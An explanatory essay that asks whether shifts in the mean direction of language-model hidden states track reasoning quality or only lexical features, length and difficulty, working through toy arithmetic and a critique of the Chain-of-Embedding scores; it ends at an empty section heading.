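# Whether shifts in the mean direction of a model's hidden states track reasoning quality or only surface lexical features

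## Mean hidden states, angles and reasoning quality: the terms of the question

A large language model is a program that writes text one small piece at a time and represents each piece as a long list of numbers. Researchers can average these lists over many pieces of text and examine the direction of the average. Several groups report that this direction shifts differently when a model solves a problem than when it fails, and they propose the shift as an easily computed sign of good reasoning. Other groups find that the same averages change with the choice of words, the format of the task, the length of the response or the difficulty of the problem. Any of these could make the average correlate with correct answers even if the numbers did not reflect how well the model reasoned.

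Part of the disagreement comes from loosely defined terms. "A shift in the mean" can refer to at least three different measurements, and "reasoning quality" usually just means whether the final answer was right.

### Tokens, layers and hidden states

A language model processes text as tokens, which are words, parts of words, digits or punctuation marks. It assigns each token a starting vector (an ordered list of numbers) and passes it through a series of processing stages called layers. The vector for one token at one layer is a hidden state. Each hidden state has 1,024 numbers in Qwen3-0.6B, a small open model from Alibaba with 28 layers, and 5,120 in the larger Qwen3-14B, which has 40 layers.

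Each layer adds something to the vector that arrives from the layer below. Hong, Zhou and colleagues (2025), in *The Reasoning-Memorization Interplay in Language Models Is Mediated by a Single Direction*, write the step as

h(l) = h(l−1) + a(l) + m(l)

Here h(l) is the hidden state at layer l, a(l) is the output of the attention module, which brings in information from earlier tokens, and m(l) is the output of a small network that processes each token by itself. A hidden state therefore combines the identity of its own token with information from earlier tokens. *Everyone Was Right* (2026) attributes 19% to 38% of the variation in a token's hidden state to the word itself and 56% to 72% to the particular context, so both sides of the dispute have some basis.

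Most current models write out intermediate working before they answer. *Evaluating Step-by-step Reasoning Traces* (Lee and Hockenmaier, 2025) divides the full text into a query, a reasoning trace (also known as the chain of thought) and an answer. In one set of runs in *Reasoning Models Don't Just Think Longer, They Move Differently* (2026), the traces averaged around 40,000 tokens. At that length, a model with 40 layers produces about 1.6 million hidden states for a single problem. That is too many to compare individually between two responses, so researchers average them.

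### The mean and the angle

A mean hidden state is the average of the hidden states of a set of tokens at one layer. For a response of n tokens with hidden states z₁ to zₙ it is

h = (z₁ + z₂ + … + zₙ) / n

which is how Wang, Zhang and colleagues (2024), in *Latent Space Chain-of-Embedding Enables Output-Free LLM Self-Evaluation*, compute it, once for every layer. The result has as many entries as a single hidden state. The hope behind it is that whatever belongs to individual tokens partly cancels, while whatever the tokens share remains.

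Like any vector, a mean hidden state has a length and a direction. To compare the directions of two means a and b, one multiplies them entry by entry, adds up the products (this sum is the dot product, a · b) and divides by both lengths:

cosine similarity = (a · b) / (‖a‖ ‖b‖)

The cosine similarity of two means is 1 when they point the same way, 0 when they are at right angles and −1 when they point in opposite directions. Its arccosine is the angle between them. For example, the toy means a = (3, 4) and b = (4, 3) have a dot product of 24 and both have length 5, so their cosine similarity is 24/25 = 0.96 and the angle is about 16 degrees. Doubling a to (6, 8) changes its length but not the angle.

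Many studies instead use the difference in means, which is the vector obtained by subtracting one mean from the other. For the toy pair, b − a = (1, −1), which points in a very different direction from either mean. The difference in means can also be large when the angle between the means is zero. For example, (3, 4) and (6, 8) point in the same direction, but their difference is as long as the first vector. A finding about one measure therefore doesn't automatically apply to the other.

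### Three comparisons that share a name

The first comparison keeps the response fixed and varies the layer. Each layer has its own mean hidden state for the same tokens, and the angle between the means of neighbouring layers measures how far the model's processing turns the mean from one layer to the next. Chain-of-Embedding, the method of Wang and colleagues, builds its score partly from these angles.

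Alternatively, one can fix the layer and vary the position in the text. This means cutting the chain of thought into segments, averaging the hidden states in each, and comparing early means with late ones to see how the mean moves as the model writes. *Tracing the Traces* (Vilas, Yousefi and colleagues, 2025) uses this approach for its Latent-Trajectory signals, with segments of 500 tokens. Some movement is expected whatever the quality of the argument, because the words of a solution also change between its opening and its conclusion.

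Both of these yield a number for a single response without correctness labels. The comparison between groups does need labels. A researcher sorts examples into two groups, such as correct and incorrect responses or two kinds of task, averages each group's hidden states at one layer, and takes the difference in means as a direction. Hong and colleagues contrast questions that call for working out, such as a short sum with brackets, with questions that call for recall, such as the capital of the United States. *Beyond Fixed Directions* (Nabi, 2026) scores a new example along such a direction by subtracting the average of the training examples from the example's hidden state and taking the dot product with the direction, scaled to length one. A high score means the example lies towards the first group.

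For the reasoning-against-recall version, Hong and colleagues take one hidden state per question, at the last token of the question, and average over questions. The model has not yet started its answer at that point, so the resulting direction can separate kinds of question very well without showing whether the model goes on to reason soundly about any of them.

### What counts as good reasoning

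Lee and Hockenmaier sort the criteria in the literature into four categories. A step is grounded if it agrees with the facts in the query, and valid if it contains no error of inference or calculation. It is coherent if the earlier steps supply what it relies on (a step that adds 42 to 16 is incoherent if no earlier step produced the 42), and it has utility if it helps to reach the correct answer. *Measuring AI Reasoning* (Nwadike, Iklassov and colleagues, 2026) calls a whole trace valid when its steps are correct under the rules of the domain and consistent with one another and with the conclusion. It distinguishes validity from faithfulness, which is whether the trace reflects what the model actually relied on, so a faithful trace can still contain a bad argument. In what follows, reasoning quality means that the steps are valid and lead to the answer.

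Hardly any study of mean hidden states measures whether the reasoning steps are sound. Vilas and colleagues, for example, define the quality of a trace as its likelihood of leading to a correct solution. Studies judge the answer instead of the steps mostly for practical reasons. An answer can be checked against a key, but checking the steps requires human annotators or another model as judge, because no program can mechanically verify ordinary prose. Prominent training recipes for reasoning models also reward the correct answer and ignore the content of the steps.

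Answer correctness fails as a substitute for reasoning quality whenever a wrong step leads to the right answer. Mang, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Curing "Miracle Steps" in LLM Mathematical Reasoning with Rubric Rewards*, illustrate this with the fraction 16/64, where striking out both 6s is an invalid method but gives the correct answer, 1/4.

How often a model reaches a correct answer through an invalid reasoning trace depends heavily on how hard the problem is. Puduppully, Iyer and colleagues (2026), in *Correct Answers, Invalid Traces*, trained small models on synthetic word problems for which a program can check that each quantity is defined before it is used, that each step uses the right inputs and correct arithmetic, and that the trace ends at the quantity asked for. Correct answers and valid traces nearly always occurred together on problems like those in training, but less often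 on problems that needed more steps than any in training. At the hardest level, 31.6% of correct answers had invalid traces. More than half of these traces passed the checks on syntax and arithmetic and failed only because a step used the wrong quantity. In the paper's running example, two quantities both equal 21, so a trace that differs from a valid one by a single letter can use the wrong quantity and still reach the right number.

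These models have 124 million parameters, tiny by current standards, so the exact share may not hold for larger ones. But the pattern recurs elsewhere. Lee and Hockenmaier cite a figure of 51.8% for invalid traces with correct answers on Omni-MATH, a set of olympiad-level problems. In *Filtered Reasoning Score*, Pathak, Chen and colleagues (2026) found two models with the same 63.6% accuracy on a mathematics benchmark, but the quality of their most confident traces differed by 16.5 points out of 100. That gap is approximate because a language model graded the traces, and it came within one point of human graders on a five-point scale 78% of the time. Correctness is a fair stand-in for quality on easy, familiar problems but a worse one on hard problems, where a warning signal would be most useful.

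### Probes, AUROC and confounds

A linear probe is a simple classifier that takes a hidden state, multiplies each entry by a learned weight, adds up the results and predicts a label from the sum. The model under study stays unchanged; the researcher trains only the weights of the probe. Sahoo, Jain and colleagues (2026), in *Linear Probes Detect Task Format, Not Reasoning Mode*, for example, trained a probe on hidden states of Qwen3-14B to tell deductive, inductive and abductive questions apart, and it was right every time. (Abduction is inference to the best explanation.)

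Researchers usually evaluate methods that produce a score rather than a yes-or-no label by their AUROC (area under the receiver operating characteristic curve), which is the probability that a randomly chosen correct response scores above a randomly chosen incorrect one. If three correct responses score 0.9, 0.7 and 0.4, and two incorrect ones score 0.6 and 0.2, the correct response scores higher in five of the six possible pairs, so the AUROC is 0.83. Guessing gives 0.5 and perfect separation gives 1. A value well below 0.5 is also informative, because reversing the sign of the score raises the AUROC above 0.5. Researchers routinely do this with length, since longer responses tend to be wrong more often.

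A confound is a variable related to both a signal and what the signal is supposed to measure, so it can produce the link between them. In Nabi's first comparison of mathematics problems with factual questions, for example, prompt length alone separated the two groups with an AUROC of 0.994. After Nabi matched the groups for length, that figure dropped to 0.66. A classifier that saw only which words occurred and how often still reached 0.991, and the difference in means between hidden states reached 1.00. Because word counts alone separate the groups almost perfectly, the hidden-state result provides little evidence that the direction captures anything beyond vocabulary.

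A probe for valid reasoning can respond to whether the final answer is correct, as Sun, Yeo and colleagues (2026) showed directly in *An Enigma of Artificial Reason*. They had models grade solutions with a correct answer but an obvious flaw in the steps. Linear probes on the models' hidden states found some representation of valid reasoning, but it did not reliably mark the flawed solutions as invalid. When the researchers swapped in the hidden states of a wrong final answer, both the representation and the grade often flipped. The models were grading solutions they had not written, so the result may not hold for hidden states that arise while a model writes its own.

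### The rival explanations

Wang (2026), in *LLM Reasoning Is Latent, Not the Chain of Thought*, distinguishes the visible text, the path of the hidden states and the amount of computation, and criticizes experiments for tending to change all three at once. The rival explanations for shifts in the mean are mostly specific cases of this problem.

Word choice is the most obvious surface feature that could explain a shift in mean direction. When *A*-Thought-V2* (2026) sorted reasoning steps by the angle of their movement, steps below 30 degrees featured words such as "substitute" and "simplify", while those between 30 and 60 degrees featured "thus" and "check". Position in the text is another possible explanation, since conclusions come late. *Beneath the Surface of Chains-of-Thought* (2026) found that position alone helps to predict what kind of reasoning operation a passage performs. Format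 is a third when the groups being compared come from different benchmarks. In the study by Sahoo and colleagues, each type of question came from its own dataset, and one dataset offered two answer options while the others offered four. A probe for the dataset was exactly as accurate as the probe for the type of reasoning.

That leaves length and difficulty, which are hard to separate. Hard problems lead to longer responses and more wrong answers, and *Reasoning Models Don't Just Think Longer, They Move Differently* reports that a linear probe can recover a problem's difficulty from the hidden states. A signal that tracked only difficulty would therefore predict correctness across a mixed set of problems. A within-problem comparison, between correct and incorrect attempts at the same problem, controls for difficulty but not for length. *Does Your Reasoning Model Implicitly Know When to Stop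 Thinking?* (2026) cites a finding that, among AIME 2025 competition problems with both right and wrong attempts, the longer response was more likely to be the wrong one in 72% of cases.

### Why the distinction matters

An internal signal of good reasoning would be useful because it would require little computation. Once the model has run, Wang and colleagues' score takes milliseconds and needs no labels. Such a signal could be used to pick the best of several sampled answers, stop a chain of thought that is making no progress, or warn a user that an answer rests on a bad argument.

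These uses place different requirements on the signal. A confounded score may be good enough for picking answers as long as the confound holds, although if the confound is length, one could simply count tokens. A warning system is harder to build because it must detect fluent responses of ordinary length that go wrong at one step. Training requires even more care because it changes the model to fit the signal. *Reasoning or Memorization?* (2026) already uses such a signal in training. Its method computes the difference in means between reasoning tasks and recall tasks once at the start, then uses that fixed direction throughout training to judge whether a response leans towards reasoning. If the direction mainly separates mathematical vocabulary from trivia vocabulary, the training rewards the model for using mathematical words.

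## What averaging hidden states keeps and what it loses

We can partly work out how strongly vocabulary can influence a mean hidden state using simple arithmetic, before looking at any experiment. The first step is to split each hidden state into a part that belongs to the word and a part that comes from the context.

### Word parts and context parts

Take one layer of a model and give each word v a vector w(v), the average of that word's hidden states over a large collection of text. Adler, Byers and Crovella (2026), in *Attention Mean Fields Predict Average Representation Dynamics and Reveal Context-Specific Computation*, call this average the word's centroid. (Strictly speaking the units are tokens, but "word" is easier to read.) The hidden state at position t is then

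hₜ = w(xₜ) + cₜ

where xₜ is the word at that position and cₜ is whatever remains, which comes from the context. Averaging over all the tokens of a response gives

mean hidden state = Σ f(v) · w(v) + c̄

Here f(v) is the fraction of the response's tokens that are the word v, the sum runs over the whole vocabulary, and c̄ is the average context part.

The first term depends only on word counts. If correct solutions contain more equals signs and incorrect ones contain more instances of "wait", the first term differs between the two groups. The direction of the mean can then differ too, even if the average context part is the same in both.

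If the context parts at different positions are unrelated to each other, their average shrinks with the square root of the number of tokens, so over 400 tokens it is about a twentieth of the typical size of a single one. Context parts that point the same way at many positions survive averaging, and these could include the topic, the language, the format and perhaps the soundness of the argument. *Everyone Was Right* reports that context outweighs the word in single tokens, but those shares don't carry over to means, because much of the context may cancel while a difference in word frequencies does not.

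Late-layer states also depend on vocabulary because the model uses them to predict the next token. *Neural Collapse Is Forbidden* (2026) grouped these states by the token that came next and attributed 4% to 13% of their variance to the specific token, beyond its broad category. Over a whole response, the next tokens are the same tokens shifted by one place, so the average of this contribution is also a sum weighted by word counts.

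The equations above are exact if cₜ is defined as the remainder. They become an approximation when we assume that the context part affects every word in the same way. *Everyone Was Right* tested this assumption with words such as "walk", which can be a noun or a verb. If it held, the average state of "walk" as a verb would equal an overall average plus one vector for "walk" and one for verbs. This sum left out less than 1% of the word-and-class structure at the input but 5% to 24% at the deepest layer. The models tested had at most 1.4 billion parameters, and the study covered only a few dozen English words for each grammatical distinction.

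The additive model works well in other settings. In *Task Vector Geometry Underlies Dual Modes of Task Inference in Transformers* (2026), models had to infer a hidden task from their context, and late in a long context the task and the current token together explained most of the variance in hidden states. The additive model is good enough to show how word counts can affect a mean, but not to justify treating c̄ as a measure of context with all the vocabulary removed.

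### A small change that matters and a large one that doesn't

Suppose a language has two words, A with the word part (1, 0, 0) and B with the word part (0, 1, 0). The context part adds 0.1 on the third axis at every token of a valid argument and subtracts 0.1 at every token of an invalid one.

A valid response with 80% A and 20% B has the mean (0.8, 0.2, 0.1). An equally valid response with the proportions reversed has the mean (0.2, 0.8, 0.1). The dot product of the two means is 0.33 and each has a squared length of 0.69, so their cosine similarity is 0.33/0.69 = 0.48. The angle between them is about 61 degrees, although the responses differ only in vocabulary.

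If the words stay at 80% A and 20% B but the argument becomes invalid, the mean moves from (0.8, 0.2, 0.1) to (0.8, 0.2, −0.1). The cosine similarity is 0.67/0.69 = 0.97, and the angle is about 14 degrees. Yet the third entry alone is enough to separate valid from invalid responses without error, whatever their words. The mean can therefore keep information about validity even when the angle is small, and a large angle can occur without any change in the reasoning.

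The difference in means avoids the problem only if the two groups use the same words. In that case it is (0, 0, 0.2), exactly along the validity axis. But suppose the valid examples are 80% A and the invalid ones 80% B. The difference is then (0.6, −0.6, 0.2), and the word entries account for 95% of its squared length. Scoring new responses by their dot product with this vector gives 0.34 to an invalid response written mostly in A and −0.34 to a valid one written mostly in B. The invalid response ranks higher, even though the direction perfectly separated the examples used to compute it.

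A trained network can show the same imbalance. *Representation biases* (Lampinen, Chan and colleagues, 2025) describes a small network that learned to output two properties of its input, one easy (a linear function of the input) and one hard (a highly nonlinear function). It got both right on all the test inputs. In the layer just before the output, the easy property explained over 50% of the variance and the hard one only about 5%. When the researchers compared networks by the overall similarity of their internal states, this network looked much like one trained on the easy property alone.

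Part of the reason is that networks tend to learn easy properties first, and properties that are learned early or occur often take up more of the variance. Word identity is both easy and frequent, since the model receives it directly at every token, whereas the validity of an argument is neither. Lampinen and colleagues didn't test validity, so applying their result to it is an inference, but one that makes the toy example's proportions plausible.

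### Order and spread

Adding vectors gives the same total in any order, so the mean cannot register the sequence in which the states occurred. Compare two sequences of four hidden states:

- (1, 0), (0, 1), (1, 0), (0, 1)
- (1, 0), (1, 0), (0, 1), (0, 1)

The sequences [(1, 0), (0, 1), (1, 0), (0, 1)] and [(1, 0), (1, 0), (0, 1), (0, 1)] both have the mean (0.5, 0.5). The first switches states at every step, covering a total distance of 4.24, while the second switches once and covers 1.41. If (1, 0) went with calculating and (0, 1) with checking, a solution that checks each calculation would have the same mean as one that leaves all the checking to the end. Cutting a response into segments, as Vilas and colleagues do, recovers the order of the segments but not the order within each one.

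The mean of a model's hidden states is computed from those states, so it can't contain more information than they do about a text's author, a proof's validity or anything else. *Where Does Authorship Signal Emerge in Encoder-Based Language Models?* (2026) makes this information-theoretic argument and adds that two passages with the same function words in a different order become indistinguishable after averaging. That is true of fixed word vectors but too strong for hidden states. Reordering the words changes what attention brings in at each position, so the states change and their mean usually does too. Averaging therefore discards the order of the states but can keep information about word order that the model has already encoded in them.

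The validity of reasoning often depends on word order. "Every square is a rectangle" is true and "every rectangle is a square" is false, though both contain the same words. Gangloff (2026) studied such relations between mathematical concepts in *Concept vectors reflect only the symmetric part of the conceptual structure*. Each concept's vector was the average hidden state over up to 90 short texts about the concept, minus the average over all concepts. The vectors reflected how closely two concepts were related but not which one included the other, and simple word statistics did at least as well.

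The model did represent the relation that the average missed. A probe on its hidden states could tell whether an object was an instance of a given structure, while the same kind of probe on word statistics could not. A different average also captured the relation. It used questions about objects, took the state at the token naming the object, and subtracted the average for objects that were not instances. Gangloff averaged only the last state of each text, so the result doesn't directly measure the effect of averaging over all the tokens of a response. It does show that an average can miss a logical relation that the states contain, depending on what is averaged. *The Geometry of Reasoning* (Zhou, Wang and colleagues, 2025) likewise found that shuffling logical steps left the positions of the states similar but made their step-to-step changes much less similar.

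The mean also discards spread. Four copies of the state (0.5, 0.5) have the same mean as the two sequences above, although the copies don't vary. Yusupov, Maksimov and colleagues (2025) measure part of this spread in *Token Homogenization under Positional Bias*. They scale every state to length one, average the results and take the length of that average. It is 1 for the four identical states and 0.71 for either alternating sequence. In the three models they examined, this value was notably higher in later layers than in earlier ones, so a mean direction describes individual tokens better in the later layers.

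In practice, the loss of spread can be minor. *Why Mean Pooling Works* (Hara, Kurita and colleagues, 2026) introduces a score from 0 to 1 that is high when two texts have similar means but differently spread states. Over pairs of Wikipedia texts, it averaged 0.396 for BERT, an older language model, but only 0.018 for GTE-base, a version of BERT further trained to compare texts. That training acts on the averages, which may be why each text's states cluster around their mean. Models that write out solutions get no such training, and the paper did not test generation or reasoning, so the low score for GTE-base may not hold for those models.

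### The component that all states share

Hidden states at a given layer are spread unevenly across directions, a property researchers call anisotropy. They share a large common component, so even unrelated states tend to have a positive cosine similarity. Adding such a component to the two-word example, as a fourth entry of 10 in every token's vector, shrinks the 61-degree angle to 4.8 degrees and the 14-degree angle to 1.1, even though the words and the validity stay the same.

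Averaging strengthens the compression. Mitra and Kumar (2026), in *Mean-Pooled Cosine Similarity is Not Length-Invariant*, model each state as a shared vector plus random noise. Averaging preserves the shared vector and shrinks the noise. In one check, they used random vectors of 4,096 numbers with no language model involved. Although these vectors have no content, the formula with those settings gives an angle of about 89 degrees between two single states and about 45 degrees between two averages of 100 states each.

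The usual remedy is centring, which means subtracting an average over some reference set before computing angles. Mu and Viswanath (2017), in *All-but-the-Top*, centred fixed word vectors, also removed a few dominant directions, and got better results on tests such as word similarity and analogy. *Ablating Archetypes* (2026) reports that centring a small language model's hidden states reduced the average cosine similarity between their cluster centres from 0.362 to 0.002. Adler and colleagues centre before computing any of their metrics for the same reason.

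Centring removes what all the responses share, but not differences in word frequency. *Uncovering hidden geometry in Transformers via disentangling position and context* (2023) splits each hidden state into a global mean, a position part, a context part and a remainder. The context part is a sequence's mean state minus the global mean, which makes it a centred mean hidden state. Despite its name, it reflects how often each word appears in the sequence, along with everything else that sets the sequence apart.

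In the toy example, centring on the average of all four kinds of response (both word mixes, each valid and invalid) has this effect:

| What changes | Original angle | With the shared component | After centring |
|---|---|---|---|
| Word proportions only | 61° | 4.8° | 153° |
| Validity only | 14° | 1.1° | 27° |

The angles are large again, but the one caused by words is still much larger. The result also depends on the reference set. If that set contained only responses with 80% A, half of them valid and half invalid, centring would remove the word part too and leave (0, 0, 0.1, 0) and (0, 0, −0.1, 0), which are 180 degrees apart. The same two responses can be 1, 27 or 180 degrees apart depending on what the researcher subtracts, so angles from studies that centre differently are not comparable. The difference in means avoids this problem because it stays the same when the same vector is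 subtracted from both means.

### What the arithmetic can establish

Looking at changes between layers does not fully remove the word part. In *Truth as a Trajectory*, Damirchi, Meza De la Jara and colleagues (2026) argue that persistent content from the words and the prompt dominates raw states and lets probes learn lexical patterns. They therefore subtract each layer's state from the next. This removes whatever stays constant, but a word's average state also moves from layer to layer. Adler and colleagues could predict much of that movement from the model's weights, its input vectors and the average attention between pairs of words. In GPT-2, an early OpenAI model, the predicted and actual averages had a centred cosine similarity above 0.9 through the middle layers. A change between layers therefore still includes a term weighted by word counts, and the angle between the means of neighbouring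 layers also depends on those counts.

Differences in word counts could therefore explain any shift in a mean hidden state that accompanies them. Whether they do depends on the sizes of the lexical and context effects, which can't be determined from the arithmetic alone. The earlier swing from 80% A to 20% A was large. If A's share falls only from 55% to 45%, the change in words turns the mean by about 11 degrees, while a change in validity turns it by 16. Two attempts at the same problem may well use nearly the same vocabulary, in which case the context part could produce most of the shift.

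Even a shift that comes entirely from word choice could be related to reasoning quality. A model that checks its work will write "check" more often, and if checking leads to better solutions, the frequency of "check" is a real but indirect sign of quality. But a model can also write "check" without checking anything, and the words would contribute the same amount to the mean.

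## Angles between layers as a predictor of correct answers

The idea that angles between mean hidden states can predict correct answers comes mainly from Chain-of-Embedding, a method that Wang and colleagues posted in 2024 and published at the machine-learning conference ICLR in 2025. They designed it to score a single response without correctness labels, extra samples or the model's output probabilities.

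### From layer means to a score

Let h(0) be the mean of the response's token vectors before the first layer, and h(l) the mean after layer l, up to the last layer L. Each step from one layer to the next covers a distance and turns through an angle:

distance(l) = ‖h(l+1) − h(l)‖

angle(l) = angle between h(l) and h(l+1)

A response whose first and last means lie far apart will naturally cover more ground. To correct for this, Wang and colleagues divide every distance by the straight-line distance from h(0) to h(L), and every angle by the angle between h(0) and h(L). They then average over the L steps:

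Mag = (1/L) · Σ distance(l) / ‖h(L) − h(0)‖

Ang = (1/L) · Σ angle(l) / (angle between h(0) and h(L))

Correct responses tended to have a larger Mag and a smaller Ang, so the simpler of their two scores is the difference:

CoE-R = Mag − Ang

Suppose the means at three successive layers are (1, 0), (1, 1) and (0, 1). Each of the two steps turns the mean by 45 degrees, and the first and last means are 90 degrees apart, so Ang is the average of 45/90 and 45/90, or 0.5. Each step covers a distance of 1, and the straight-line distance from first to last is about 1.41, so Mag is the average of 1/1.41 and 1/1.41, or about 0.71. CoE-R is Mag minus Ang, or about 0.21.

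Ang would still be 0.5 if the total turn were 10 degrees instead of 90. When a mean turns steadily in one plane, by up to 180 degrees in total, the angles between layers add up to the first-to-last angle, so Ang is exactly 1/L. In a model with 28 layers that is 1/28, about 0.036. No response can score lower, because the angles between layers can't add up to less than the first-to-last angle. Ang rises above 1/L only when the mean takes an indirect path. If it passes through the same three points in the order (1, 0), (0, 1), (1, 1), it turns 90 degrees and then comes back 45, so Ang is 1.5, Mag is 1.21 and CoE-R falls to −0.29. Ang therefore measures detours in direction, and the size of a direct shift in the mean direction doesn't affect it.

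The division also makes the score depend on vocabulary. Before the first layer, every occurrence of a word has the same vector in these models, so h(0) depends only on word counts. A different choice of words is therefore enough to change the first-to-last angle. If the means of two responses both turn through 120 degrees in total, but their first-to-last angles are 80 and 60 degrees, the responses get different values of Ang.

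Wang and colleagues also propose a second score, CoE-C, because one abnormally large value can swamp the subtraction in CoE-R. CoE-C treats each step as an arrow in a plane, with the step's distance as its length and the step's angle as its bearing. It averages the arrows and takes the length of the average:

CoE-C = √[ (average of d(l) · cos a(l))² + (average of d(l) · sin a(l))² ]

In the paper's pseudocode, d(l) is the distance divided by the first-to-last distance, while a(l) is the raw angle. The paper proves that lengthening a single step raises CoE-C by no more than it raises CoE-R, and CoE-C is more robust in this sense.

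CoE-C responds to uneven turning between layers but not to the average amount of turning. Adding 20 degrees to every angle rotates all the arrows together and leaves the length of their average unchanged. In the three-layer example, CoE-C is 0.71 whether both steps turn by 45 degrees or both by 5. If one step turned by 0 degrees and the other by 90, it would drop to 0.5. Wang and colleagues argue that CoE-C, like CoE-R, falls as angles grow, but their argument concerns the case where one angle moves away from the others.

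### Results on seven models

The experiments covered seven models from the Llama, Qwen and Mistral families, five with 7 to 8 billion parameters and two with 70 to 72 billion. The six datasets covered four domains: mathematics (GSM8K's school word problems and MATH's competition problems), reasoning (CommonsenseQA and TheoremQA, which has university-level questions built around theorems), knowledge (MMLU) and reading comprehension (Belebele). Each model answered each question once, step by step, always generating the most probable next token. A final answer counted as correct only if it exactly matched the reference answer.

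They compared the two scores with ten label-free alternatives. These included asking the model whether its answer was right, measuring the entropy (spread) of its output probabilities, and checking whether several sampled answers agreed. The AUROCs below are averages over the seven models.

| Domain | CoE-R | CoE-C | Best alternative |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mathematics | 0.69 | 0.75 | 0.66 |
| Reasoning | 0.63 | 0.64 | 0.55 |
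| Knowledge | 0.64 | 0.64 | 0.56 |
| Understanding | 0.67 | 0.65 | 0.59 |

Both scores beat every alternative on average, and in mathematics CoE-C did best on the largest model, Qwen2-72B, with 0.84. But the scores are still weak as a filter. A CoE-C threshold low enough to accept 95% of the correct answers also accepts 73% of the wrong ones in mathematics and 84% to 88% in the other domains.

These figures are hard to reconcile with the paper's statement, based on plots of Mag against Ang for Qwen2-7B, that the distributions of correct and incorrect responses "do not overlap" in any domain. If correct responses formed a separate group with larger Mag and smaller Ang, CoE-R, which subtracts Ang from Mag, should have an AUROC close to 1. For this model it reached 0.76 in mathematics and 0.63 on knowledge questions. Correct and incorrect responses differ on average, but their distributions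 overlap a great deal.

The CoE scores need no training, which did help when the task changed. On Llama3-8B, Wang and colleagues tested two earlier detectors trained on labelled factual errors. The better one scored 0.83 on TruthfulQA, the dataset it was developed on, against 0.75 for CoE-C. On GSM8K, MATH and TheoremQA, both trained detectors scored between 0.44 and 0.51, while CoE-R scored between 0.68 and 0.75. The comparison mostly shows that a detector trained on factual errors can fail on mathematical ones.

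### How much of the prediction comes from the angle

For four of the smaller models, Wang and colleagues also scored responses by distance or angle alone. These are the results for two of them:

| Model and domain | Distance alone | Angle alone | CoE-R | CoE-C |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama3-8B, mathematics | 0.745 | 0.717 | 0.725 | 0.731 |
| Llama3-8B, reasoning | 0.556 | 0.627 | 0.631 | 0.559 |
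| Llama3-8B, knowledge | 0.618 | 0.639 | 0.642 | 0.625 |
| Llama3-8B, understanding | 0.569 | 0.643 | 0.648 | 0.585 |
| Qwen2-7B, mathematics | 0.757 | 0.681 | 0.758 | 0.767 |
| Qwen2-7B, reasoning | 0.620 | 0.645 | 0.667 | 0.627 |
| Qwen2-7B, knowledge | 0.611 | 0.619 | 0.631 | 0.619 |
| Qwen2-7B, understanding | 0.710 | 0.695 | 0.719 | 0.709 |

The angle predicts correctness on its own, but in mathematics it is a weaker predictor than distance, and adding it to distance barely improves the prediction. On Llama3-8B, distance alone beats both scores that combine the two. Outside mathematics, the angle predicts better than distance in five of the six comparisons, and on Qwen2-7B the two together beat either one alone.

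CoE-C closely follows distance alone, as expected of a score that ignores the average angle. The two differ by at most 0.016 in these eight rows. Llama2-7B is an exception, with a gap of 0.09 on reading comprehension, so uneven turning can matter. But the paper's best-known result, an AUROC of 0.75 in mathematics, comes from CoE-C and probably depends much more on how far the means move than on how their direction changes.

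On Qwen1.5-7B, subtracting the angle lowered the scores. In mathematics, CoE-C scored 0.77 and distance alone scored 0.75, but CoE-R scored 0.38, which is worse than guessing. CoE-R is the distance term (Mag) minus the angle term (Ang), so the angle term must have caused the drop. On knowledge questions, the score fell from 0.62 with distance alone to 0.49 with CoE-R. Wang and colleagues call these cases anomalies and recommend CoE-C because it is less sensitive to them. Reversing the sign would fix the score, but a user would need labelled answers to know that the sign was wrong, and the method is meant to work without labels.

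Where smaller angles go with correct answers, the cause may partly be the length of the vectors. The same sideways move turns a long vector less than a short one, which is also why a large shared component shrinks angles. Wang and colleagues explain their finding this way. In a two-dimensional projection, the middle-layer means of incorrect responses lay closer to the origin, so the steps between them made larger angles. Such projections usually subtract the average first, however, so the plot's origin may not be the zero point from which the angles are measured.

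### Fast and slow thinking

Wang and colleagues motivate the method with an analogy to human thought. Psychologists such as Daniel Kahneman distinguish quick, intuitive thinking from slow, deliberate thinking, and errors tend to come from the quick kind. The paper treats the sequence of layer means as the model's "latent thinking path", on the grounds that lower layers handle word forms and syntax and higher layers handle meaning. A correct answer should then follow a more roundabout path than a wrong one. *Beyond Scalars* (2026), which uses Chain-of-Embedding as a baseline, also describes it as looking for the detour patterns of correct reasoning.

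Correct responses covered more relative distance, which agrees with this prediction. They also turned less, which contradicts it, because Ang measures detours as much as Mag does. The paper interprets the extra distance as careful thought and the extra turning in incorrect responses as instability. If extra movement can be interpreted either way, the analogy could fit almost any outcome, so the results do little to support it.

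Another problem with the analogy is that every token passes through the same layers whether the answer is right or wrong, so a longer path between layers involves no extra computation. Slow thinking in a language model would more naturally mean a longer chain of thought, but no experiment in the paper varies how much the model deliberates. Every prompt requests a step-by-step solution, never an immediate answer. The results show a modest correlation between layer geometry and correct answers, and the fast-and-slow account is a guess about its cause.

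### Missing controls for words, length and difficulty

None of the ten alternatives to Chain-of-Embedding scores a response by the words it contains. The closest test to a control for vocabulary used grade-school problems in 11 languages, and Chain-of-Embedding kept its advantage in nearly all of them. English wording therefore can't be the whole explanation. But correct and incorrect solutions can also differ in wording within each of the other languages, and the test would not detect that.

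The researchers also did not test how well response length alone, measured by a simple token count, predicts correctness. They capped responses at 2,048 tokens, and nearly all responses finished before the cap, but Llama3-8B failed to finish 6.5% of its MATH solutions, or about 326 of 5,000. A solution that is cut off before it states an answer will nearly always be marked wrong, so in these cases extreme length and incorrectness go together. *Reasoning Models Don't Just Think Longer, They Move Differently* concludes, for movement across tokens, that one cannot interpret hidden-state geometry independently of response length. It is unclear whether the same holds for angles between layers, since dividing by the first-to-last angle may cancel some of the effect of length.

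The paper examines difficulty only by comparing datasets. On Qwen2-7B, Chain-of-Embedding was slightly ahead of the alternatives on GSM8K and CommonsenseQA, which the researchers class as easy, and far ahead on MATH and TheoremQA, which they class as hard. They suggest that harder tasks produce more complex paths that contain more information. It's also possible that a signal of difficulty predicts correctness better on datasets where difficulty varies widely, such as MATH, which has five levels.

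The researchers evidently computed an AUROC for each dataset before averaging, since Llama3-8B's CoE-C scores of 0.712 on GSM8K and 0.750 on MATH average to the 0.731 reported for mathematics. The AUROCs therefore don't compare responses from an easy dataset with responses from a hard one. But each question has only one response, so it is impossible to compare correct and incorrect responses to the same question.

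A test on another kind of model suggests that the choice of baseline can matter a lot, though how much will vary. In *Operational Proto-Introspection in Looped Language Models* (2026), adding hidden states to a baseline of only the model's output probabilities raised the AUROC for predicting correctness by 0.153. When the baseline also included six features of the question, the gain was about 0.05.

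### Later head-to-head tests

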